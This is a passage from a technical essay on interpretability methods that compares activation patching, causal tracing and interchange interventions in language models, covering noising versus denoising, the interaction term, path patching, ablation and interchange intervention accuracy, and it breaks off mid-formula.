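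Corrupting a prompt with noise and replacing its tokens can give noticeably different results. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely noticeable when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They did not conclude that the noise results were illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the more concentrated effect. Still, a reader who assumes the original heatmap came from token replacement would expect a much sharper peak from that method than Zhang and Nanda found.

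Corrupting a prompt with noise does not supply a second answer to compare with the correct one. Zhang and Nanda therefore had to use "Rome" from the natural prompt pair to calculate a logit difference for a noisy Eiffel Tower prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* says that in activation patching the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

### Mistaking a patch for a test of an algorithm

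*Agentic Large Language Models* describes putting clean activations into a corrupted run and observing "whether this interchange intervention restores the correct output". It scores the result as the indirect effect divided by the total effect, with the probability of the target answer as Y. If the clean run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the corrupted run 0.1 and the patched run 0.66, the indirect effect is 0.56, the total effect is 0.7 and the score is 0.8. The calculation needs no high-level model of the network's algorithm and no alignment between variables and sites.

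The textbook's phrase is correct under Geiger and colleagues' definition. They define an interchange intervention as an operation on a single causal model, and the network counts as one. Comparing the network with a second model is a further step. But a reader who knows the term from the BERT experiment would expect an algorithm like INFER, with a named variable and a predicted label for each swap. That reader might mistake an effect of 0.8, which in the textbook is the share of probability recovered, for an interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that the network followed a proposed algorithm in 80% of cases. The textbook's remark that patching helps researchers reach "rigorous causal proof" could reinforce the mistake.

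### Four facts to state

A paper can prevent both mistakes, whatever name it uses, by stating four facts:

1. **Replacement value.** This could be an activation from another prompt, an activation from the same prompt without noise, an average or zero. If it comes from another prompt, the paper should give that prompt or explain how the researchers chose it.
2. **Base.** The paper should give the input and any noise added to it. Together with the replacement value, it determines the direction, so readers need not agree on which prompt is "clean".
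3. **Site.** The paper should give the layer, the token position and the component, and say how many activations the researchers replaced at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds a useful detail for experiments that sample many sites, which is to record how the researchers selected them.
4. **Predicted output, if any.** If the researchers tested an algorithm, the paper should say what output it predicts after each swap. If they only measured a change, it should say so.

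Existing advice covers much of this. Heimersheim and Nanda compare techniques by their source, their base and whether the researcher looks for restored or broken behaviour. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* warns that results depend on the source and destination prompts, the type of corruption, the size of the site and the metric. Neither list includes the output that an algorithm predicts.

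The pyvene paper shows why the fourth fact needs its own entry. Wu and colleagues use the same prompts, about the capitals of Spain and Italy, in two examples. The first is a plain interchange intervention on three numbers in an MLP output, for which they specify no expected answer. The second uses distributed alignment search to train a direction in the residual stream after a later layer. If that direction carries the capital associated with the country, swapping it should change the answer to Italy's capital, so the training code includes the label "Rome".

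## The view that all three are one operation

The case for treating the three names as one operation starts with *Causal Abstraction*, in which Geiger and colleagues formally define an interchange intervention on a single causal model. A transformer is a causal model whether or not anyone has a theory of what it computes. They also argue that mediation analysis, path patching and ablation are all special cases of testing a high-level model, but one could accept the definition without accepting this broader claim.

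### The definition involves one model

Take a causal model N, a source input s and a site M, which can be any set of variables other than the inputs. Let Solve(N, s) be the complete list of values that the variables of N take on input s, and let Proj_M keep the entries for M and discard the rest. In slightly simplified notation, the interchange intervention is

IntInv(N, s, M) = Proj_M(Solve(N, s)).

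This is the value that M takes on the source input s. Running the model on a base input b with M fixed at that value gives the output written Y(b, M(s)) in mediation analysis.

In the algorithm that adds three numbers, the projection keeps only S = 9 from the source (4, 5, 6). For a language model, the list contains every activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the projection might keep only the layer-20 vector at "Tower". The definition also allows several sources, each for a different site. Taking S from (4, 5, 6) and w from (7, 8, 9) gives 9 + 9 = 18 for any base.

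The formula does not include a second model, an alignment, an expected answer or a measure of the output. Anyone who copies an activation from one run into another has therefore performed an interchange intervention, even if they only want to see whether the answer changes. By this standard, the swaps in BERT and those that Vig and colleagues made in GPT-2 are the same operation.

Restoring a clean hidden state in causal tracing is also an interchange intervention. The definition restricts only the replacement value, which must come from a run on some source input, and here that source is the clean prompt. No sentence produces the noisy embeddings in the base run, but one can treat them as an unusual base input or treat the noise as a second intervention in the same run.

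Replacing an activation with zero or an average does not generally count as the same operation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the averages in the study of indirect object identification are activations "that no input produces", so they have no source input.

They treat all three as names for one operation, computing the natural indirect effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes a narrower claim. It attributes the "interventional logic" of the gender bias study to activation patching, path patching and causal tracing, but not to interchange interventions.

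### Indirect effects from swaps

This operation also yields the quantities of mediation analysis. For a change of input from x to x', Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect as Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x), the output with an interchange intervention minus the output without it. The direct effect, Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x), also requires an interchange intervention. For the change from the Colosseum prompt to the Eiffel Tower prompt, the direct effect is 2 − (−2) = 4. The direct effect and the indirect effect of 3 add up to 7, while the total effect is 6, because the effect of the site can depend on activations elsewhere in the network.

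The same swap appears in Pearl's aspirin example, where the untreated patient is the base, the same patient under treatment is the source, and aspirin intake is the site.

### Full mediation as a three-variable chain

A critic could accept all this and still object that a patching study tests no hypothesis about the network. Geiger and colleagues reply that it does involve a high-level model, though a very small one:

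input → site → output.

To get from the network to this model, they merge all the inputs into one variable, all the numbers at the site into another and all the outputs into a third. They then drop every other activation from the description and absorb its influence into the mechanisms of the variables that remain. In general, the result also has a direct arrow from input to output, which stands for any influence that bypasses the site. They state that this arrow is absent exactly when the site completely mediates the effect of the input, meaning that the indirect effect equals the total effect. (The paper words this as X not being "a child of Y", apparently a slip for the reverse, since its diagram runs from X through Z to Y.)

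The reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose the two effects are equal for every pair of inputs:

Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x) = Y(x') − Y(x).

Adding Y(x) to both sides gives

Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x').

The right-hand side doesn't contain the base input x, so once the site has its value from x', x has no further effect on the output and no direct arrow from input to output is needed. Conversely, if there is no direct arrow, the output depends only on the site, and fixing the site at its value on x' must produce the output for x'. Swaps establish this only for values that the site takes on some input. If the site is set to zero, for example, the base input might still matter.

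Whether a variable is a complete mediator can depend on the choice of inputs, as the adding algorithm shows. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15. Swapping only S raises it to 12, because the third number reaches the output through w, so S is not a complete mediator. But if the third number is always 3, S is a complete mediator. For example, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3) raises the output from 6 to 12, and so does swapping only S. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the name of a landmark restrict the inputs in a similar way, which makes complete mediation easier to find.

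The chain also makes a prediction, namely that after a swap the network will give the source's output. In the landmark example, it predicts a logit difference of 4, and the patched network gives 1. The prediction is off by 3, or half the total effect. In general,

indirect effect / total effect = 1 − (Y(x') − Y(x, M(x'))) / (Y(x') − Y(x)).

The left-hand side is the normalised score that Zhang and Nanda use for patching. The fraction on the right is the chain's error as a share of the total effect. So this common patching score also measures how well the chain describes the network on that pair of inputs.

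The framework allows for such partial fits. A researcher chooses how to measure similarity between the two models' states, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. Geiger and colleagues say that probabilities, logit differences and interchange intervention accuracy can all be understood in this way.

A partial fit is usual in a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream bypasses every component, and that for an attention head the other heads in its layer are part of that bypass. A single head will therefore rarely be a complete mediator. The whole residual stream at one layer, across all positions, is always a complete mediator, even in a network with random weights. Since the exact chain is usually false for small sites and trivially true for the largest ones, the interesting finding is a small site where it nearly holds.

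Even a perfect fit would not show what the site represents. Suppose one network stores x + y at a site, and another stores x and y separately at the corresponding site and adds them later. If the third number never changes, both sites are complete mediators. A complete mediator for the landmark prompts could hold the city, the country or just the identity of the landmark. In the chain, the site's value is a vector with no meaning attached, so all these possibilities lead to the same prediction.

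### Path patching as a swap inside a swap

Path patching sends a new value along chosen paths only. Geiger and colleagues define it using recursive interchange interventions, in which the replacement value comes from a run that already contains an interchange intervention.

Consider an invented network with one number, x, as its input:

H = x, F = 2H, R = H + F, output = R + H.

H is the sender, whose value changes. R is the receiver, and F is a component that the researcher freezes so the change can't travel through it. The base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5.

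1. Run the network on the source and save H = 5.
2. Run it on the base and save F = 2. In this run H is 1, R is 3 and the output is 4.
3. Run it on the base again, with H set to 5 and F held at 2. R now comes out as 5 + 2 = 7. Save this value and ignore the output.
4. Run it on the base once more and change only R, to 7. H is back at 1, so the output is 7 + 1 = 8.

The output has risen from 4 to 8, so the direct path from H to R contributes 4. An ordinary swap of H would raise the output by 16, to 20. Of the remaining 12, 8 would pass through F and 4 would go straight from H to the output.

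Step 3 is an ordinary interchange intervention with two sources, because H takes its value from the source and F takes its value from the base. Step 4 requires recursion. R is 3 on the base and 15 on the source, so neither unaltered run supplies the value 7. With s for the source and b for the base, the two interventions are

i = IntInv(N, ⟨s, b⟩, ⟨H, F⟩)

j = RecIntInv(N, b, R, i).

Here i fixes H and F in the third run, and j fixes R in the fourth.

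Wang and colleagues used the same four runs in GPT-2 small, but they froze every attention head except the sender and let the MLPs recompute. After finding the heads that copy the right name to the output, they asked why those heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They tried every other head in turn as the sender, and the receiver was the query of a name-copying head, the vector that determines which words it attends to. Four heads stood out, and the paper concludes that they steer attention away from the repeated name. It also describes freezing as a "special case of patching", which agrees with the formal treatment.

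The same notation describes the causal tracing experiment with frozen MLPs, which needs no recursion. The hidden state takes its value from the clean prompt, and the MLP outputs take theirs from the noisy prompt, which is also the base.

Pearl had already described path-specific effects in these terms. In one of his examples, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the effect that travels from X through Z and then W to Y, Pearl gives W the new value of Z but the old value of X, and gives Y the new value of W but the old value of Z. Holding Z or W constant would block the effect, since it has to pass through both. Path patching with Z as the sender and W as the receiver gives the same result.

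### Ablation as an on/off variable

Zeros, averages and noise need a different treatment, because these values need not come from a run on any source. Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer that a damaged brain region contributes to an ability if the ability suffers. Their high-level model for ablation has an input, an output and a binary variable Z that records whether someone has ablated the site:

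input → output ← Z.

When Z is 0, the output is the network's normal output. When Z is 1, the output is a degraded response that the researcher specifies for certain inputs, and the normal output for all others. For instance, erasing the concept "dog" from a captioning network should spoil its captions for pictures of dogs and leave its other captions unchanged. The model fits exactly only if both happen.

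The variable Z is 0 if the site has the value that the input would normally give it, and 1 otherwise. Replacing that value with zero, an average or random noise normally sets Z to 1, so the same small high-level model can describe all these methods. But the model doesn't distinguish between them, even if the network behaves differently when the site is set to zero than when it is filled with noise.

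Causal tracing ablates the subject's embeddings. Adding noise to them sets Z to 1, and the expected deficit is that the network no longer answers "soccer" for Megan Rapinoe. This describes the corrupted run, and the restorations that follow are interchange interventions. Random noise fits the theory less well than zeros do, because the theory is deterministic. The approximate version of the framework permits treating each noise sample as a separate intervention and averaging the results.

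Geiger and colleagues also count resample ablation, which uses values from a different input, as a form of ablation. The same swap can therefore test two different high-level models. Suppose a researcher puts the Colosseum's activation into the Eiffel Tower run. Under the chain, the network should answer "Rome", while under the on/off model the researcher might predict only that it will stop answering "Paris". If it answers "Berlin", the result counts against the chain and in favour of the on/off model.

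Causal scrubbing also uses an on/off variable, but the researcher expects the opposite result, that the behaviour will survive. The researcher uses the hypothesised algorithm only to select sources, and never intervenes on that algorithm to see what it would do.

Geiger and colleagues say that ablation studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept but "do not characterize how" it does so. Their on/off model of ablation has no variable for the concept and its possible values.

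### Does a shared framework make the methods the same?

Fitting methods into one framework doesn't show that they are identical. The framework in *Causal Abstraction* also covers LIME, a 2016 method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's fidelity score is a special case of approximate abstraction, with only an input and an output as variables. Unlike causal tracing, LIME never replaces an activation. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently. Geiger and colleagues add that, without further grounding, such methods reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

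Two procedures can also produce the same number without being the same operation. Integrated gradients assigns each neuron a share of the output by adding up gradients between a baseline activation and the actual one. If the baseline is the source's activation, the shares at a site sum to exactly the change in output that an interchange intervention there would cause. Geiger and colleagues note that computing this change with integrated gradients is less efficient than swapping the activation.

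They can reply that they never needed the methods to be identical. Their stated aim is a common language for "explicating and comparing methodologies", and a comparison requires differences. In that language, one can state the differences precisely:

| Method | High-level model | Values of the added variable | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | input → output | No added variable | The simple model's output on unaltered runs |
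| Patching, read as a test of full mediation | input → site → output | Any vector the site can hold | The source's output |
| Ablation | input → output ← Z | 0 or 1 | A degraded output for the chosen inputs |
| Causal scrubbing | input → output ← Z | 0 or 1 | The same output as before |
| The BERT experiment | nouns → lexrel → label ← "not" | Narrower first or broader first | The label that INFER gives after the same swap |

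This reply is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the one about the definition. The definition shows that patching with another run's activation, restoring a state in causal tracing and swapping vectors in BERT are the same operation on a network. The table shows that researchers can make the same swap but need different results from it. In the BERT experiment, for example, a swap between two examples with the same value of lexrel should leave the label unchanged, even if only one contains "not". The chain predicts a change to the source's label, which in that case would be the opposite.

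The chain is also often an interpretation that someone adds afterwards. Geiger and colleagues describe the goal of mediation studies as finding complete mediators, but Vig and colleagues did not propose that any single head was one. If a head has only a partial effect, the exact chain is false for that head, but this doesn't contradict anything Vig and colleagues claimed.

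## The view that the procedures measure different quantities

On this view, experiments that give different numbers for the same site measure different quantities, even if they all fit one formal definition. The number depends on the direction of the patch and on whether the corrupted run comes from a natural prompt or from noise. In the landmark example, patching one site for one pair of prompts had an effect of 3 in one direction and 2 in the other, and both calculations are correct.

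The main evidence for this view comes from researchers who use the three names as synonyms. Heimersheim and Nanda, Zhang and Nanda, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues all list the names together and then show that results change with the settings. Their work therefore supports the claim that different settings can measure different quantities, but leaves open whether the three names distinguish those quantities.

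### An AND gate and an OR gate

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the effect of direction with two imaginary circuits. In each, two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C connects to the output. In the AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In the OR circuit, one of them is enough. Suppose A and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the researcher patches A:

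| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A from the clean run (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A from the corrupted run (noising) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, denoising only A or only B has no effect because the other input is still 0, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. In the OR circuit, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect because the other is still 1. Noising therefore finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Patching C has an effect in both directions and in both circuits.

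Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The gates show that denoising tests sufficiency only while everything else stays corrupted, and noising tests necessity only while everything else stays clean.

Their next example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random English words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already combines the two words. Restoring the head's output alone is not enough, since the neuron also needs "Peace", as in an AND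 gate. Denoising a late component can therefore restore the answer without revealing the earlier components that the circuit depends on.

OR gates correspond to redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related theorem about patching and ablations that alter the network's weights, in an idealised model. If several components each carry enough of the difference between two inputs to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one may leave it unchanged. The theorem also shows that the effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities, neither of which bounds the other without further assumptions.

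*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a site "the mechanism" for a behaviour after a successful patch, because other sites might be equally sufficient. It recommends testing both directions as a practical step, but holds that a claim of necessity for a specific input also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed.

### The interaction term

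Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the gap between the two directions exactly. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the site. Then

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives an interaction term:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, so noising measures the pure indirect effect plus INT. The two gates and the landmark example give

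AND: INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

OR: INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

landmarks: INT = 4 − 1 − 2 + (−2) = −1.

The last line also explains why the total effect was 6, although the direct effect of 4 and the indirect effect of 3 added up to 7. The total effect is the pure indirect effect plus the direct effect plus INT, which is 3 + 4 − 1.

INT measures how much the site's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. A positive INT means the site matters more when everything else is clean, and a negative INT means it matters less, for example because another component supplies the same information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a medical example in which drinking alcohol promoted infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but protected against it in older people, a difference that a single figure for alcohol's effect would hide.

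Which effect counts as "pure" depends on which input the researcher treats as the reference. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" leaves INT unchanged, but it exchanges the noising and denoising effects and reverses their signs. The word "pure" therefore doesn't mean that denoising gives the true effect of a site and noising a contaminated version.

The paper also states that "INT has been present in every activation patching study". INT is present in the networks studied, but by the paper's own result, studies that only denoise, such as those of Meng and colleagues and Zhang and Nanda, measure an effect that does not include it.

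### Why transformers produce interaction

The residual stream makes interaction possible because it carries information around every component. If an attention head outputs h, and r is everything else in the residual stream at that point, including the outputs of the other heads in the same layer, then later layers receive r + h. Patching the head changes h but not r, so later layers receive a mixture of activations from two inputs.

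Suppose that r and h are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The sum is then 2 in the clean run, 1 in either patched run and 0 in the corrupted run. What happens next depends on the later layers:

| Later layers | Clean | Denoised | Noised | Corrupted | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Output 1 if the sum exceeds 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
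| Output the sum itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is an AND gate and the second is an OR gate, but the head does the same thing in all three rows.

For later layers that respond smoothly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the site's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the site. H̄ is an average of the second derivatives of the output, which measure the curvature of the later layers' response. The interaction can therefore be large only if at least one of δ_M, δ_B and the curvature is large.

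The term is zero if the site's output is the same for both inputs, if everything around the site is the same for both, or if the effects of the two changes are additive, as in the last row of the table. When the site is the whole residual stream at one layer, nothing bypasses it, so noising and denoising give the same result.

The researchers also moved the patched activations of six heads in GPT-2 small step by step from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

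They then examined 129 small programs that Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. Researchers use such models to evaluate circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of the programs, INT was practically zero for every site and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, which largely prevents the mixing that causes interaction. A method can therefore do well on these models in either direction, even if the two directions give conflicting results on a trained language model.

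### How far the two directions disagree

To see whether the difference matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising effect and again by denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
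| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the prompt describes an event lasting from, say, 1732 to 17__, and the model has to complete the second year with a number above 32. The agreement task has the most similar prompts, which differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The two versions of the indirect object task use the same clean sentences and network, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 is due only to the different corrupted prompts.

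A correlation over all heads may exaggerate the problem, because many heads have effects near zero and their order hardly matters. But the directions also disagree about the heads that matter most. These are results for five heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The effects are changes in the logit difference, and the ranks are out of 144:

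| Head (layer.head) | Role in the circuit | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
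| 10.7 | Works against the right name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 writes the right name to the output. Its clean activation favours "Mary" even in a sentence about three other people, so denoising has a large effect. Noising has a small effect because other heads partly make up for the loss. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head in the network when measured by denoising, but noising it improves the answer.

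Head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. Noising it removes information about the repeated name from a run in which later heads would have used it. Denoising it adds that information to a run on a sentence without a repeated name, where later heads can make little use of it.

Neither ranking recovers the known circuit. The 26 heads with the largest noising effects do not include several backup heads, which can stand in for the heads that copy the name. The 26 with the largest denoising effects include only one of the nine heads that detect the repetition. The effects are averaged over prompts, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads the denoising effect varies from prompt to prompt by more than its average size.

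Making the two prompts more similar makes the two patching directions agree, but it can cause patching to miss part of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and noising then leaves all four induction heads, which help detect repetition, out of the top 26. One of these, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses the unrelated names.

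The gates are also too simple to describe every interaction. Heads that detect the repetition and heads that work against the right name both have positive INT, but they relate differently to the heads that steer attention, such as 8.6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this by noising pairs of heads. Once a steering head is noised, noising a detection head has less effect, as expected if one depends on the other. Noising an opposing head also does less damage to the wrong answer's position, but only because the opposing head was already doing less harm. For example, noising head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62.

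Interaction also affects whole groups of heads. Noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from noising only the 26 heads of the circuit. Whether the other 118 heads help or harm depends on the state of the circuit. Noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised.

"Natural indirect effect" has two conventions, so readers who compare these results with other papers need to check the formulas. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the term, the effect for head 9.9 is 0.294, which makes the head a modest contributor, but under Pearl's definition it would be 2.575, which would make it the most important head in the network.

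### Noise compared with a natural prompt

The second choice is how to produce the corrupted run. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise, as in causal tracing, with swapping prompts, as in circuit research. Noise gave the sharper peak in the factual recall experiment. They also compared the two methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in one of two ways, by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored the output of one attention head at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With the probability of the right name as the measure, they detected these heads:

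| Type of head | Replaced name | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the right name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Detects a duplicate name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Steers attention away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Works against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method detected six of these 13 heads, but the two sets differed. Some of the difference comes from using probability as the measure. Replacing the name reduces the probability of the right answer to 0.03, so a head that works against that answer can hardly lower it further. With noise, the probability is 0.13, which leaves more room for a decrease. When Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference instead, replacing the name revealed both opposing heads.

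They suspected that noise also disrupts the network's internal mechanisms, and looked for signs of this in the heads that copy the name. On clean prompts, these heads direct 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps this pattern but reverses the two names' roles. Noise splits the heads' attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

The split in attention alone is weak evidence of damage. If noise hides which name occurs twice, the question has no clear answer, and an undamaged network might well divide its attention between the two candidates. A second experiment by Zhang and Nanda provides stronger evidence. They restored the heads whose output largely determines what the copying heads attend to. The score was 1.04 with the replaced name but only 0.49 with noise, where 1 means full recovery of the logit difference. Noise must therefore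 have affected the copying heads in some way that the restored heads could not correct.

Under noise, one early head, 0.10, appeared to harm the answer, though it normally helps by signalling the repetition. It reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative. They recommended natural prompts wherever possible, and noise when no suitable replacement exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise had not seen much recent use. They noted that at a slightly lower noise level the corruption can fail, because the model still finds the right answer.

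Natural prompts also have a weakness, because a swapped prompt makes the model favour a wrong answer and the logit difference starts below zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the network can then look like a partial success. In the landmark example, a patch that made the model indifferent between Paris and Rome would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0, a third of the total effect, even if the patch carried no information about the Eiffel Tower.

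Some interventions do not push a network into an unnatural state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested patching, noising and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) on Gemma 3, a language model from Google. With all three methods, the altered activations pointed in almost the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99), and their lengths stayed within about 10%, which is also how much they vary naturally between prompts. The interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at different positions but affected the output at only one, which general damage would not explain. However, these changes were mild, whereas the noise in causal tracing has to be strong enough to make the model stop producing the answer.

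### Is causal tracing an interchange intervention?

The restoration step in causal tracing is an interchange intervention in the sense of Geiger and colleagues, but the run that receives the clean state starts from a noised prompt rather than a natural one, so it matches no real input.

For the network alone, this is only a question of how to count interventions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, counts the noise as a second intervention. The network produces an output with or without the restored state, so the indirect effect is well defined for each sample of noise.

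The difficulty appears when someone compares the network with a high-level model. That comparison needs an alignment that translates activations into values of the model's variables. Geiger and colleagues build the translation from real inputs. If an input produces an activation, they assign that activation the value that the variable has on the same input. They leave the translation undefined for activations that no input produces.

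They illustrate this with a network that receives four shapes and determines whether the first two and the last two both match or both differ. Each shape enters as a particular pair of numbers, and the alignment translates only those pairs into shapes. Adding noise to the input would almost always produce a pair with no translation, so the algorithm would have no shapes to compare.

The adding algorithm shows why restoring one variable does not solve the problem. Suppose noise garbles all three numbers in (1, 2, 3), and the researcher then restores the site that corresponds to S, the sum of the first two. S is 3 again, but the output is S + w, and w, the third number, still has no value. The algorithm therefore predicts no output to compare with the network's. If the base were (7, 8, 9) instead, with S again set to 3, w would be 9 and the predicted output would be 12.

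The formal comparison excludes the noisy run even when the restored variable alone determines the algorithm's output, because the variable for the athlete has no value in that run. Informally, it is still reasonable to predict that if the network works out the athlete's sport and then reports it, restoring "soccer" should produce "soccer" whoever the athlete is. That reasoning covers only algorithms where nothing else in the base affects the output.

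So causal tracing with noise includes an interchange intervention on the network but does not, as it stands, provide an interchange test of an algorithm. The reason is the noise, not the restoration. When Meng and colleagues copied a vector from the Rapinoe sentence into one about Shaquille O'Neal, both runs used real sentences, so an algorithm could assign an athlete and a sport to each.

The noise suited their purpose because they wanted a baseline that lacked the information needed to recall the fact, so that they could see which states brought the fact back. A sentence about another athlete instead supplies information that points to another answer.

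### Direction and source as settings

Defenders of the single-operation view can accept all these results and attribute them to different settings of one operation. Every interchange intervention requires a base and a source. Swapping the two reverses the direction of the patch, and choosing a different source changes the activations the patch inserts.

Research on causal abstraction often uses both directions without naming them. The matching task has 81 inputs, because each of its four positions can hold any of three shapes. Geiger and colleagues consider every ordered pair of base and source, which gives 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps for each intermediate variable and includes the reverse of every swap. A high-level model of the AND gate would predict all four outputs in the table, so it would also predict that the two directions disagree, with noising A having an effect and denoising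 A having none.

Newer tools present the choices in the same way. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, offers noising, denoising and zero ablation as modes of one patching tool. Its documentation recommends noising to find components that must stay intact, denoising to find components that can flip a decision on their own, and zero ablation when there is no suitable pair of inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses activations from a counterfactual input both to locate circuits and to test variables in a causal model, and calls the technique activation patching in both cases.

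The settings also cut across the three names:

| Study | Name for the experiment | Direction | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, main results | Causal tracing | Denoising | Noise |
| Zhang and Nanda | Activation patching | Denoising | Noise and natural prompts |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Activation patching | Both | Natural prompts |
| The BERT experiment on negation | Interchange intervention | Every ordered pair at the chosen site | None; all inputs are ordinary examples |

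The reply successfully defends the shared definition, but the practical point still holds, because calling direction a setting doesn't make results from different directions interchangeable. Two studies can both report "activation patching" and measure different quantities, and studies that use different names can measure the same one. A reader who learns only that someone patched head 9.9 cannot tell whether to expect an effect of 2.575 or 0.294.

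Reporting both directions takes only one more patched run per site, because the clean and corrupted outputs are the same for every site. INT can then be calculated by subtraction.

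## The view that the operation is shared but the test differs

On this view, interchange interventions differ from activation patching and causal tracing because they compare the network with a proposed algorithm. Two researchers can make the same swap, in the same direction and with the same pair of inputs, and still test different things. One measures how far the output moved towards the answer for the source input. The other first works out what the algorithm would output after that swap, then checks whether the network's output matches.

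### The steps of an interchange test

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds a and b first. Testing this takes five steps.

1. State the algorithm: S = a + b, then output = S + c.
2. State the alignment, which specifies where in the network S is. It might be the residual stream after layer 10, at the second number.
3. Choose a base and a source, and swap S in the algorithm. The result is the predicted answer.
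4. Make the same swap at the aligned site in the network and record its answer.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat with other pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the answers match. Write N(x, M(x′)) for the network's answer on base x when site M has its value from source x′, and H(x, S(x′)) for the algorithm's answer when S has its value from x′. For n pairs,

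IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(x, M(x′)) = H(x, S(x′))],

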